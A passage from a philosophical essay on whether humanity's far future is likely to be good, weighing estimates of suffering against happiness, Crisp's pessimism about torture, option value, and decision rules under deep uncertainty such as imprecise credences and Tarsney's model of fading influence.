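Of the resources that go to deliberate good or deliberate harm, relief then gets 0.2 × 0.25 × 39/40, or about 5%, and deliberate harm gets 1/40, or 2.5%. Our descendants would relieve about twice as much suffering as they deliberately caused. The critic accepts the other numbers but thinks the ratio should be at most 10 to 1. At 10 to 1, relief gets 4.5% and deliberate harm gets 10%, so our descendants would deliberately cause more than twice as much suffering as they relieved. The two are equal at about 21 to 1. The original ratio was a wild guess, and nobody has good enough evidence to say whether the true ratio is above or below 21 to 1.

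### Could our descendants stop if it was going badly?

People who are unsure whether the future will be good sometimes argue that we should keep humanity going and let our descendants decide. If our descendants learn that settling space would be a mistake, they can stay on Earth, whereas extinction is irreversible. The benefit of leaving a decision to people who will know more is called *option value*.

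Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that survival has some option value but think it is small. They illustrate this with made-up numbers for the value of settling space. They assume that future agents are equally likely to be indifferent or to have exactly the values we would have after reflection. They also assume that we are equally likely to conclude, after reflection, that preventing suffering matters most or that happiness matters too.

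| What we would conclude after reflection | Indifferent agents | Good agents |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing suffering matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Happiness matters too | −5 | +100 |

The average of the four numbers is −3.75. If good agents can decide not to settle space when it would be bad, the −10 becomes 0 and the average rises to −1.25. But the −100 stays, because indifferent agents would see no reason to stop. So the agents most likely to use the option not to settle well are those who would have done the least damage without it.

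Tomasik makes a similar objection. He thinks that if people discovered a vast new source of computing power, most would use it to run many more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Future people may know much more than we do and still choose badly.

### What do the published estimates measure?

Tomasik gives a probability of about 70% that if humans or their successors colonize space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. He counts only suffering, not happiness, so this is not the probability that the future will be bad. A galaxy with a trillion blissful people and a few thousand miserable ones would count towards the 70% if its settlers hadn't prevented at least as much misery elsewhere. He also leaves out any compromises that people who want to reduce suffering might reach with everyone else.

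He leaves a 30% chance that there will be less suffering, which is perhaps surprisingly high given how easily a larger population could contain more. One of his reasons is that our descendants might discover suffering where nobody now suspects it, even in basic physical processes, and find a way to reduce it. His 70% estimate is only about 1.2 doublings from even odds, so it is far from certainty.

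Even someone who counts only suffering can't infer from the 70% that extinction would be better, because somebody else might settle the same stars. In one of Tomasik's examples, alien settlers would cause one unit of suffering and humane settlers from Earth would cause half a unit. But Earth's settlers have a 50% chance of losing their humane values, in which case they would also cause one unit, so the expected suffering from Earth is 0.75 units. Earth settling space would then be better only if aliens had a more than 75% chance of settling it otherwise. Tomasik finds a chance that high hard to believe.

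Another sceptic went through 23 arguments about whether human expansion into space would be good, scored how strongly each counted for or against it, and added up the scores in several ways. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40% of the time, weakly positive 30% of the time, and almost never highly positive.

These percentages show how often different ways of combining one person's (and sometimes other people's) judgments gave each answer about the *expected* value. They aren't the chances of a bad or good future, and the expected value can be low even when a wonderful future is quite likely. The sceptic advises readers not to take such numbers too seriously and concludes only that the expected value of expansion isn't highly positive.

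Small changes in the question can produce very different estimates. One researcher gave a 30% chance that it would be good to press an imaginary button that lowered the risk of human extinction and did nothing else. But he gave a 75% chance that real efforts to lower the risk are good, mostly because work on AI could also prevent some of the worst futures.

### If nothing can make up for torture

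The philosopher Roger Crisp, in *Pessimism about the Future*, reaches a pessimistic view without forecasting anyone's values. He imagines an asteroid that is about to destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent any from evolving again. An optimist thinks the impact would be bad overall, a pessimist thinks it would be good, and an agnostic thinks we can't tell. Crisp argues that pessimism is at least as reasonable as optimism or agnosticism, though he says he isn't claiming that it is true.

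Crisp's argument uses the example of an hour of torture by electric shock, in which the victim feels terror, humiliation and despair as well as pain. He thinks it is as reasonable to believe that no amount of happiness could make up for that hour as to believe that some amount could. If no amount could, the future is bad whatever else is in it, because it will contain far more than one hour of such agony.

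A well-known objection is that we can get from a sore fingernail to torture in tiny steps, each only slightly worse than the one before. If enough happiness can make up for the fingernail but not for the torture, then at some step a slight increase in voltage must produce suffering that no amount of happiness can make up for. Crisp replies that we can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing exactly how many hairs separate the bald from the rest. This is only partly convincing, because it doesn't matter much where baldness begins, but on his pessimist's view one extra volt could determine whether a galaxy full of happy people was worth creating.

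Crisp also considers someone who gets an extremely long and happy life but must endure the hour of torture as 3,600 separate seconds, spread far apart. Choosing death instead seems mad, which suggests that happiness can make up for the torture. He answers that we can't grasp how bad dread and terror are by thinking about one second at a time. People who accept the 3,600 seconds may be failing to add them up.

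His best point is that most people who think happiness can outweigh torture have never been tortured, and even those who have may not remember properly what it was like. The writer Harriet Martineau, who suffered terrible pain from a tumour, reported that within a few hours she could no longer imagine it. This should make us less confident in our comparisons, though it doesn't show that the pessimist's comparison is right.

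If a forecaster accepts the pessimist's moral claim that nothing can outweigh torture, she can easily be nearly certain that the future will be bad, since somebody will almost certainly be tortured for an hour. So she has to defend her credence in the moral claim rather than her forecast. She also can't just multiply that credence by what is at stake, because then even a 1% credence would settle every decision, which is the problem of fanaticism again. Crisp allows that some experience might be so good that it outweighs any amount of suffering, although he finds this less plausible. A small credence in that would settle every decision the other way.

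### Disagreements about agents and disagreements about suffering

People who argue about whether the future will be good often agree about what our descendants will do but disagree about how much weight to give suffering. *Critique of MacAskill's "Is It Good to Make Happy People?"* objects that *What We Owe the Future* never addresses whether any goods can outweigh extreme suffering, a question that predicting people's behaviour would not answer.

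We can separate the two disagreements in a simple case. Suppose a future contains some number of happy lives for every life of agony, and each happy life counts as +1. The table shows the total value per life of agony, depending on how many happy lives it would take to make up for one life of agony.

| Happy lives for each life of agony | One makes up for it | 100 make up for it | 10,000 make up for it | No number does |
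|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +9 | −90 | −9,990 | Bad |
| 1,000 | +999 | +900 | −9,000 | Bad |
| 1,000,000 | +999,999 | +999,900 | +990,000 | Bad |

Evidence about our descendants can change which row of the table a forecaster expects, and MacAskill's asymmetry, the agnostic's reply and the 40-to-1 ratio all concern that choice of row. Only a moral argument can change which column she uses, and Crisp disagrees with most optimists about the column. The claim that suffering can be five times as intense as happiness belongs with the forecast because it is about what minds can feel, whereas the claim that suffering matters five times as much as equally intense happiness is a moral one. Both would give the same −5 in the earlier example, so they are easy to confuse.

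The distinction also affects how much she gains by leaving the decision to our descendants. If she trusts them but doesn't know which column is right, survival has a lot of option value, because they may work out the answer and act on it. Brauner and Grosse-Holz point out that if she worries they won't care about suffering at all, she gains nothing by letting them decide.

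## Does deep uncertainty rule out near-certainty?

Most of the probabilities in these arguments are guesses, and the people who use them usually admit it. John made his up, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz called their 40-to-1 ratio a wild guess. Some philosophers think guessing itself is a mistake. They call our uncertainty *deep* when we have no principled way to choose one precise probability. If our uncertainty about the far future is deep, it may seem that nobody can be 99.9999% sure of anything about our descendants' values, and that the one-in-a-million forecaster must be wrong.

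Whether this follows depends on how we should respond to deep uncertainty. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, discusses a well-known example from Daniel Ellsberg. An urn contains 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the rest are black or yellow, but nobody tells you how many there are of each. How confident should you be that the next ball is black? You could respond in three ways:

- Spread your credence over the possibilities. There could be any number of black balls from 0 to 60, and if you treat all 61 numbers as equally likely, your credence in black is 1/3.
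- Adopt an *imprecise credence*, a belief that a set of probabilities represents better than a single number does. Your credence in black then ranges from 0 to 2/3.
- Decline to assign any credence to black. You can still say that the chance of red is 1/3.

The imprecise response uses a set of *probability functions*, each of which assigns a probability to every claim. Each possible number of black balls gives us one function. All 61 functions give red a probability of 1/3. The probabilities of black and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3 across the set, but within any one function they add up to 2/3. We would lose that information if we wrote down only a separate range for each colour.

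Suppose the forecaster's critic has a set of three probability functions, which give our descendants a one-in-a-million, 1% and 30% chance of pursuing moral goods. His opinion is the whole set, not one member he has yet to identify. On all three functions, the chance that our descendants won't pursue moral goods is at least 70%, so he can say that they probably won't, but nothing more definite.

### Does ignorance set a minimum?

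A critic might say that we know very little about the far future, so nobody should have an extreme credence about it. This is a good reply to someone who says that the probability is precisely one in a million. Getting there from even odds takes enough evidence to halve the odds about twenty times, and someone who knows very little doesn't have that much evidence.

But it doesn't follow that the probability is higher than one in a million. If the critic adopts a range from one in a million to 30%, the range still includes the pessimist's number. He can object that the evidence doesn't single out her number, but it doesn't single out an optimist's 1% either. To show that the probability is at least 1%, he would have to rule out every lower number, and he can't do that by pointing out how little we know.

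Knowing very little sometimes requires an extreme credence. Someone who has no idea which lottery ticket will win should be nearly certain that any particular one won't. It can also require a precise intermediate credence. Mogensen describes the philosopher James Joyce's example of a coin with one black side and one grey side. Its bias could be anything, but you know that somebody drew it at random from an urn in which every coin biased towards black is matched by one equally biased towards grey. Your credence that it will land grey should therefore be exactly 1/2.

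The critic also needs to decide what his range means. He might mean that the evidence permits any number between one in a million and 30%. The forecaster may then choose one in a million, as long as she accepts that others may reasonably choose 30%. Or he might mean that everyone ought to adopt the whole range, and only in that case is her precise number a mistake.

He can raise the bottom of the range only by making further judgments. Suppose he uses the earlier formula for how likely agents are to reach a narrow target if something may draw them towards it. He puts the chance of such a draw between 0.1% and 20%, and the chance that it succeeds between 1% and 50%. With a million alternatives, the probability then ranges from about one in 91,000 to 10%. This excludes the forecaster's one in a million, but not 99% confidence that agents won't pursue moral goods. The bottom of the range is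 this high only because he judged that a draw is at least 0.1% likely and succeeds at least 1% of the time.

### When even the sign is open

A range of probabilities makes it hard to say whether survival is good at all. Suppose the chance of a very good future, worth 1, is between one in a million and 30%, the chance of a very bad one is between one in a million and 10%, and all other futures are worth 0. The table shows the expected value at each combination of extremes.

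| Chance of very good future | Chance of very bad future | Expected value if the bad is as bad as the good is good | Expected value if it is five times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 in a million | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 30% | 10% | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 0 | −0.000004 |
| 1 in a million | 10% | −0.1 | −0.5 |

So the expected value could be positive or negative in either column. Averaging the numbers in a column wouldn't settle which, because that would treat the four rows as equally likely, and ranges are needed only when we can't say how likely each row is.

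The table allows any chance of a good future to be paired with any chance of a bad one, but the two chances may be linked, like those of the black and yellow balls. Suppose the critic is sure that a very good future is at least ten times as likely as a very bad one, though he can't say how likely either is. Even if the bad future is five times as bad as the good one is good, the expected value of survival is at least half the chance of the good future. That is positive on every function in his set, though it may be as small as 0.000005. The asymmetry between good and harmful aims might support a link like this. If so, he can be deeply uncertain about both futures and still know that survival is better than extinction.

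### Old ladies and bed nets

The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, distinguishes ignorance that should worry us from ignorance that shouldn't. Her example of the harmless kind is helping an old lady across the road. Helping her delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive and therefore which children they have. Everything those children do is partly a consequence of helping her.

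These effects don't fade over time, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. If they add up like the steps of a random walk, their total tends to grow. So we can never be much more than 50% confident that helping the old lady makes the world better overall. But we have no more reason to think that helping her will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that ignoring her will, so we give the two possibilities equal credence. They then drop out of the expected value, leaving only the benefit to her. Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and thinks it is unproblematic, even though the principle of indifference fails as a general rule.

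In cases of *complex* cluelessness, there are reasons on both sides, and they don't cancel out by symmetry. Mogensen compares two charities. The Make-A-Wish Foundation grants wishes to seriously ill children, and an average wish costs about $7,500. The Against Malaria Foundation distributes bed nets and, by the estimate Mogensen cites, saves a young child's life for about $4,500, so giving to it seems obviously better.

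But saving children also affects how many people there will be. The population may grow because more children survive, or shrink because parents who expect their children to live have fewer of them. Studies disagree about which effect is larger, and we can't settle the question by counting the studies on each side, because their methods have different weaknesses. It's also unclear whether we should want a larger population, since more people put more strain on nature but also invent more things. Any of these effects could slightly change the risk of human extinction, and even a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point could outweigh the direct benefits in an expected-value calculation.

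Mogensen thinks the evidence is equivocal enough that a reasonable person's set should include at least one function on which granting wishes is better. He combines this with the *maximality rule*, which says that we should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set:

A ≻ B if and only if EV_P(A) > EV_P(B) for every P in the set

Under this rule, someone who only wants to do as much good as possible doesn't have to prefer bed nets to wishes, or wishes to bed nets.

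Mogensen is inclined to believe that the usual rankings of charities are right, but he doesn't know of a convincing decision theory that supports them without understating our ignorance. He admits that his case for such a wide set of credences rests largely on intuition, because philosophers have no accepted theory of how imprecise our credences should be.

Forecasting our descendants' values looks like a case of complex cluelessness. Competition, patience, reflection and lock-in give us reasons that point in different directions, and no two of these reasons are symmetric. Suppose survival is worth between −0.5 and +0.3, and a project would raise our chance of surviving by one percentage point. The project is worth between −0.005 and +0.003, so the maximality rule doesn't favor either funding it or doing nothing. Mogensen suspects the same is generally true of projects to improve the far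 future, because we can't observe whether they work.

### Does knowing nothing make the future worth nothing?

Spreading credence evenly gives a much more definite answer. *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, considers the case where we are entirely ignorant about whether the future will be good or bad overall. It gives each a 50% chance and assumes that every amount of good is as likely as the same amount of bad, so the expected value of the far future is exactly zero. Preventing extinction is still worth something because it saves the people who would otherwise die, but the preprint finds it less cost-effective than certain global health charities.

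Valuing the survival project at exactly zero calls for different actions than valuing it at "somewhere between −0.005 and +0.003", though both may sound like ways of saying that we have no idea. If funding the project is worth exactly zero, adding a small certain benefit, such as one life saved, makes it better than doing nothing. If we adopt the range, the extra life is worth far too little to make the project positive on every function, so we still have no preference. We also can't treat the project without that benefit as exactly as good as doing nothing.

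The preprint gives two reasons for thinking that we are so ignorant. The first is Karl Popper's argument that history depends heavily on what people discover, and nobody can predict future discoveries, because anyone who could would already have made them. The second is the poor record of long-range forecasts. The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* forecasts no more than two years ahead, and even population and climate projections rarely go beyond the next 130 years.

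These are good reasons not to extrapolate a few centuries of moral progress over a million years, but much weaker reasons to treat good and bad futures as equally likely. We can't predict what physicists will discover, but we can be confident that nobody will use it to build a perpetual-motion machine. A 50% chance of a bad future is also a substantive forecast, and justifying it would require showing that good and harmful aims are balanced. The preprint also considers a weaker kind of ignorance, under which we should allow for our uncertainty without treating good and bad as equally likely. This is easier to accept, but it no longer gives zero.

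### Too many things to estimate

In his paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Crawford concludes that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to a good future. He argues that the outcome depends on a vast number of factors, many of them unknown, which interact in complicated ways.

His own model of altruists and fanatics illustrates the problem. We could estimate the size of each group today by asking people what they value. But to run the model forward, we would also need to know how fast each group will spread in every later generation, when social life may be nothing like ours. If the model tracks only the number of people in each group, it leaves out important factors, such as which group has the weapons. We could define "rate of spread" to cover every source of influence, but then nobody could estimate it.

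Crawford doesn't think altruists could be confident even if they had all the influence. They might fail to give powerful AI systems the values they intended, or succeed and later discover that they had chosen the wrong ones. They might also end up in a disastrous conflict with aliens. He recommends looking for better ways to forecast how good the future will be, and for actions that reliably improve it or at least reduce the risk of a terrible one.

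All this counts against any precise forecast, including 50%, but it doesn't tell us whether a good future is likely. Crawford adds in a footnote that the future could go badly in many ways and well in rather few. That is in tension with his conclusion, because if we have no principled way to weight the possibilities, we can't learn much by counting the good and bad ones, as we saw with Thornley's die.

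### Are optimists biased by evolution?

If the evidence doesn't determine a number, people have to rely on their judgment, and one sceptic thinks we should be especially suspicious of optimists' judgment. People who believe that humanity should survive and multiply probably have more children, and perhaps try harder to stay alive, than people who believe the opposite. So natural selection would favour this belief whether or not it was true. If selection explains why optimists think that preventing extinction is good for the very long run, the fact that they believe it is poor evidence that it's true, though the sceptic doesn't claim that it's false.

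A critic replied that stories like this are too easy to invent. To show that natural selection favoured a belief, we need evidence that people inherit a tendency to hold it and that this tendency helped our ancestors reproduce. Nobody has such evidence for beliefs about the next million years. We could just as easily say that selection favoured pessimists, because they notice dangers that optimists miss, or people with no opinion, because thinking about the distant future takes effort and didn't help anyone find food. Many people also feel nothing is especially good about creating extra happy people. We wouldn't expect this feeling to be so common if evolution had made us want as large a future as possible.

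The sceptic answered that people who don't think about the long run are irrelevant, because the question is why most people who do think about it favour survival. The sceptic added that "save humanity and have more children" surely helps people reproduce more than its opposite does.

That is plausible if it means that most of us like being alive and are fond of children. But the critic seems right that evolution is unlikely to have selected beliefs as specific as one about digital minds in other galaxies. The argument gives us some reason to put less weight on optimistic hunches, but it doesn't support pessimism. If people would feel optimistic whether or not the future was going to be good, their optimism isn't evidence either way. An optimist who accepts the argument should widen her range, perhaps a lot, but not move it towards one in a million.

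### The case for choosing a number

The most obvious objection to ranges is that someone has to choose where they end. If we have no principled reason to say 5% rather than 6%, we also have none to end a range at 30% rather than 35%. Defenders of imprecise credences can reply that the ends are vague too, and Mogensen mentions a version in which probability functions belong to the set to different degrees, but someone would still have to choose the degrees.

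We can also give a single credence and still acknowledge how little we know, by being ready to change it. Two people might each give a credence of 5%, one to a familiar kind of accident and the other to our descendants pursuing moral goods. After a year of research, the first might still say 5%, while the second might say 0.1% or 40%. On this view, we should make our best estimate, admit that it is fragile, and choose the action with the highest expected value. Mogensen calls this approach to cluelessness naive. Lewis (2023) notes in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that Greaves grants it "may in the end be the correct one", though she thinks the alternatives are worth exploring.

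Wide ranges also take a lot of evidence to narrow. Suppose the critic with the range from one in a million to 30% gets evidence that is 100 times as likely if our descendants will pursue moral goods as if they won't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that each function assigns by 100. The bottom of his range rises to about one in 10,000 and the top to about 98%, so this strong evidence makes his range more than three times as wide. Raising the bottom from one in a million to above 50% would take evidence as strong as twenty heads in a row is for a coin being two-headed rather than fair. If his range had included every number between 0 and 1, no evidence of this kind would narrow it, because some function would always have started low enough to stay near 0.

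People still have to make decisions. Imagine that the oracle from earlier offers the critic a choice between £100 if our descendants will devote most of their resources to moral goods and £100 if some number of coin tosses all land heads. With one toss, he should prefer the coin. With twenty, he should prefer the bet on our descendants, because even the bottom of his range is slightly higher than the chance of twenty heads. For anything from two tosses to nineteen, the maximality rule lets him take either. He will still take one of them, and if he always switches from the coin to our descendants at, say, six tosses, he seems no different in practice from someone whose credence is between 1% and 3%.

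Adam Elga used a pair of bets to argue that credences should be precise. Suppose your credence that it will rain ranges from 20% to 80%. One bet pays you $15 if it stays dry and costs you $10 if it rains. The other pays you $15 if it rains and costs you $10 if it stays dry. Each bet has a negative expected value on some of the credence functions in your set, so the maximality rule lets you refuse both, even though taking both would guarantee you $5.

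Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback. He says we could call the two refusals irrational only if we denied that a series of rational choices is always rational. We could avoid the problem by judging each action by its lowest expected value on any function in the set, but that would require everyone to act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct.

Another alternative allows only actions that are best on at least one function. This could rule out paying for wishes, even if the maximality rule doesn't. If bed nets do harm on some function because they increase the population, family planning may well beat wishes on that function, though that depends on family planning's own side effects, which are also uncertain.

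These objections don't prove that we should always have precise credences. If two careful people with the same evidence give 0.1% and 20%, and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasoning, a range may be the more honest answer. But the objections do show that we still have to make judgments when we adopt a range.

### How fast does our influence fade?

Precise credences can still be useful when we know very little, as the philosopher Christian Tarsney shows in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. One is to buy vitamin A supplements, which he estimates would give people about 10,000 extra years of healthy life. The other is to reduce the risk of human extinction, which he very cautiously assumes would raise the probability of civilization surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion.

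Surviving the next thousand years doesn't guarantee surviving the next million. Later events might destroy civilization anyway, or a new species might build another one after we had gone. In both cases, it would no longer matter whether we survived the first thousand years. Tarsney supposes that such *nullifying events* happen at an average rate of *r* per year, so the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt). The expected value of the money spent on survival is

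EV = p × ∫ v(t) e^(−rt) dt

where p is the increase in the probability of survival and v(t) is how much better it is, per year, to have a civilization at time t than not to have one. If our descendants spread into space at a constant speed, v(t) grows roughly with the cube of time, because they reach stars in an expanding sphere. If they stay on Earth, it is constant.

| Nullifying events | Chance of none in 100,000 years | Value compared with supplements, if we settle space | Value compared with supplements, if we stay on Earth |
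|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 years | Practically zero | 0.0003 times | 0.00001 times |
| 1 per 10,000 years | 0.005% | 3.3 times | 0.0001 times |
| 1 per 100,000 years | 37% | 33,000 times | 0.001 times |
| 1 per million years | 90% | 47 million times | 0.01 times |

If we settle space, reducing extinction risk is better than buying supplements as long as nullifying events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If we stay on Earth, the threshold is about once every 83 million years.

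Nobody knows the real rate, but Tarsney's argument doesn't depend on knowing it. He thinks there is at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that we settle space and, if we do, at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rate is one event per million years or less. The probability of both is at least one in a million, and a millionth of 47 million is 47. So even with these small probabilities, spending the money on survival is at least 47 times as good as buying supplements. Tarsney is uneasy about this because most of the expected value comes from a chance of about one in 50 quintillion that both assumptions are true and the money makes a difference. He suspects that relying on such a small chance may be fanaticism.

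Uncertainty about the rate also makes a difference more likely to last than the average rate would imply. Suppose we think it equally likely that nullifying events happen once every 10,000 years and once every million years. A difference we make now then has about a 45% chance of lasting 100,000 years, which is the average of its chances under the two rates. Averaging the rates themselves would wrongly give 0.6%. The longer a difference has already lasted, the more likely it is that the slower rate is correct.

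Tarsney defends his minimum credences by saying that we should spread our credence widely because we are enormously uncertain. One of the article's reviewers was willing to assign credences as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ to two of his other assumptions, that our descendants will use the energy of stars very efficiently and that they will travel at 80% of the speed of light or more. Reaching that figure from even odds would take as much evidence as about 3,300 heads in a row. Tarsney thinks this figure is overconfident but admits that the evidence doesn't settle the matter indisputably. His best argument is that the technology seems feasible and our descendants would have understandable reasons to use it. This is a stronger argument than our uncertainty because it favors these outcomes in particular.

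### What the model implies about values

Tarsney's main calculations assume that civilization is worth having. He notes that if it drifted between good and bad states, the expected value of its survival could be close to zero. But he doubts this, because the good and the bad would have to cancel out almost exactly. The symmetry in *Axiological Cluelessness* has the same problem.

We can adapt the model to follow our descendants' values directly. Suppose civilization survives, and that events turn it towards moral goods at an average rate of *g* per year and away from them at a rate of *a*. After enough time, its starting values hardly matter, and the chance that it is pursuing moral goods at any given moment settles at

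g / (g + a)

The chance that civilization is pursuing moral goods at some distant moment is one in a million only if events that turn it away from them happen nearly a million times as often as events that turn it towards them. If civilization loses interest in moral goods after an average of 100 years, it must take an average of about 100 million years to regain it. Competition might produce such a lopsided ratio, but the forecaster would need to explain how. If she gives even 1% credence to the two rates being equal, her overall credence that civilization is pursuing moral goods then must be at least 0.5%.

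This calculation assumes that values keep changing. If they were locked in, the answer would depend on which values were in place at the time. The calculation also requires her to have a precise credence about the rates. If her credence is imprecise, and some probability functions in her set give equal rates only a one-in-a-billion chance, one in a million may still be within her range.

### Which near-certainties survive?

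The three responses to deep uncertainty leave room for different kinds of near-certainty.

| Claim | Credence spread over possibilities | Imprecise credence | No credence about far-future values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not everyone will come to share John's exact tastes | Near-certainty survives | It survives if every function gives at least 99% | It doesn't survive |
| Most resources won't go to moral goods (at least 99% sure) | It survives only with strong evidence | It survives if every function gives at least 99% | It doesn't survive |
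| Most resources won't go to moral goods (99.9999% sure) | It survives only with extremely strong evidence | It may survive as one end of a range | It doesn't survive |
| The future will contain an hour of torture | It survives | It survives | It survives |

The last row holds in every case because uncertainty about the distant future doesn't extend to next year. We have plenty of evidence that somebody will be tortured soon, and nothing that happens a million years from now can change that. Crisp's pessimist can therefore admit that he can't predict our descendants' values without weakening his argument.

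Only the second and third rows matter to our forecaster. If she spreads her credence over many possible futures, including some in which reflection or kindness draws agents towards moral goods, she will find it very hard to stay at one in a million. If she adopts an imprecise credence, she may keep one in a million as the bottom of her range, but she can't use it as her estimate. For example, she can't say that survival is nearly worthless if other probability functions in her set imply that it is very valuable.

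A pessimist who declines to assign any credence can't be accused of overconfidence, but she also no longer has a forecast to support the claim that survival matters less than people think, or that trying to improve our descendants' values is hopeless. She also can't tell an optimist that his 30% is too high.
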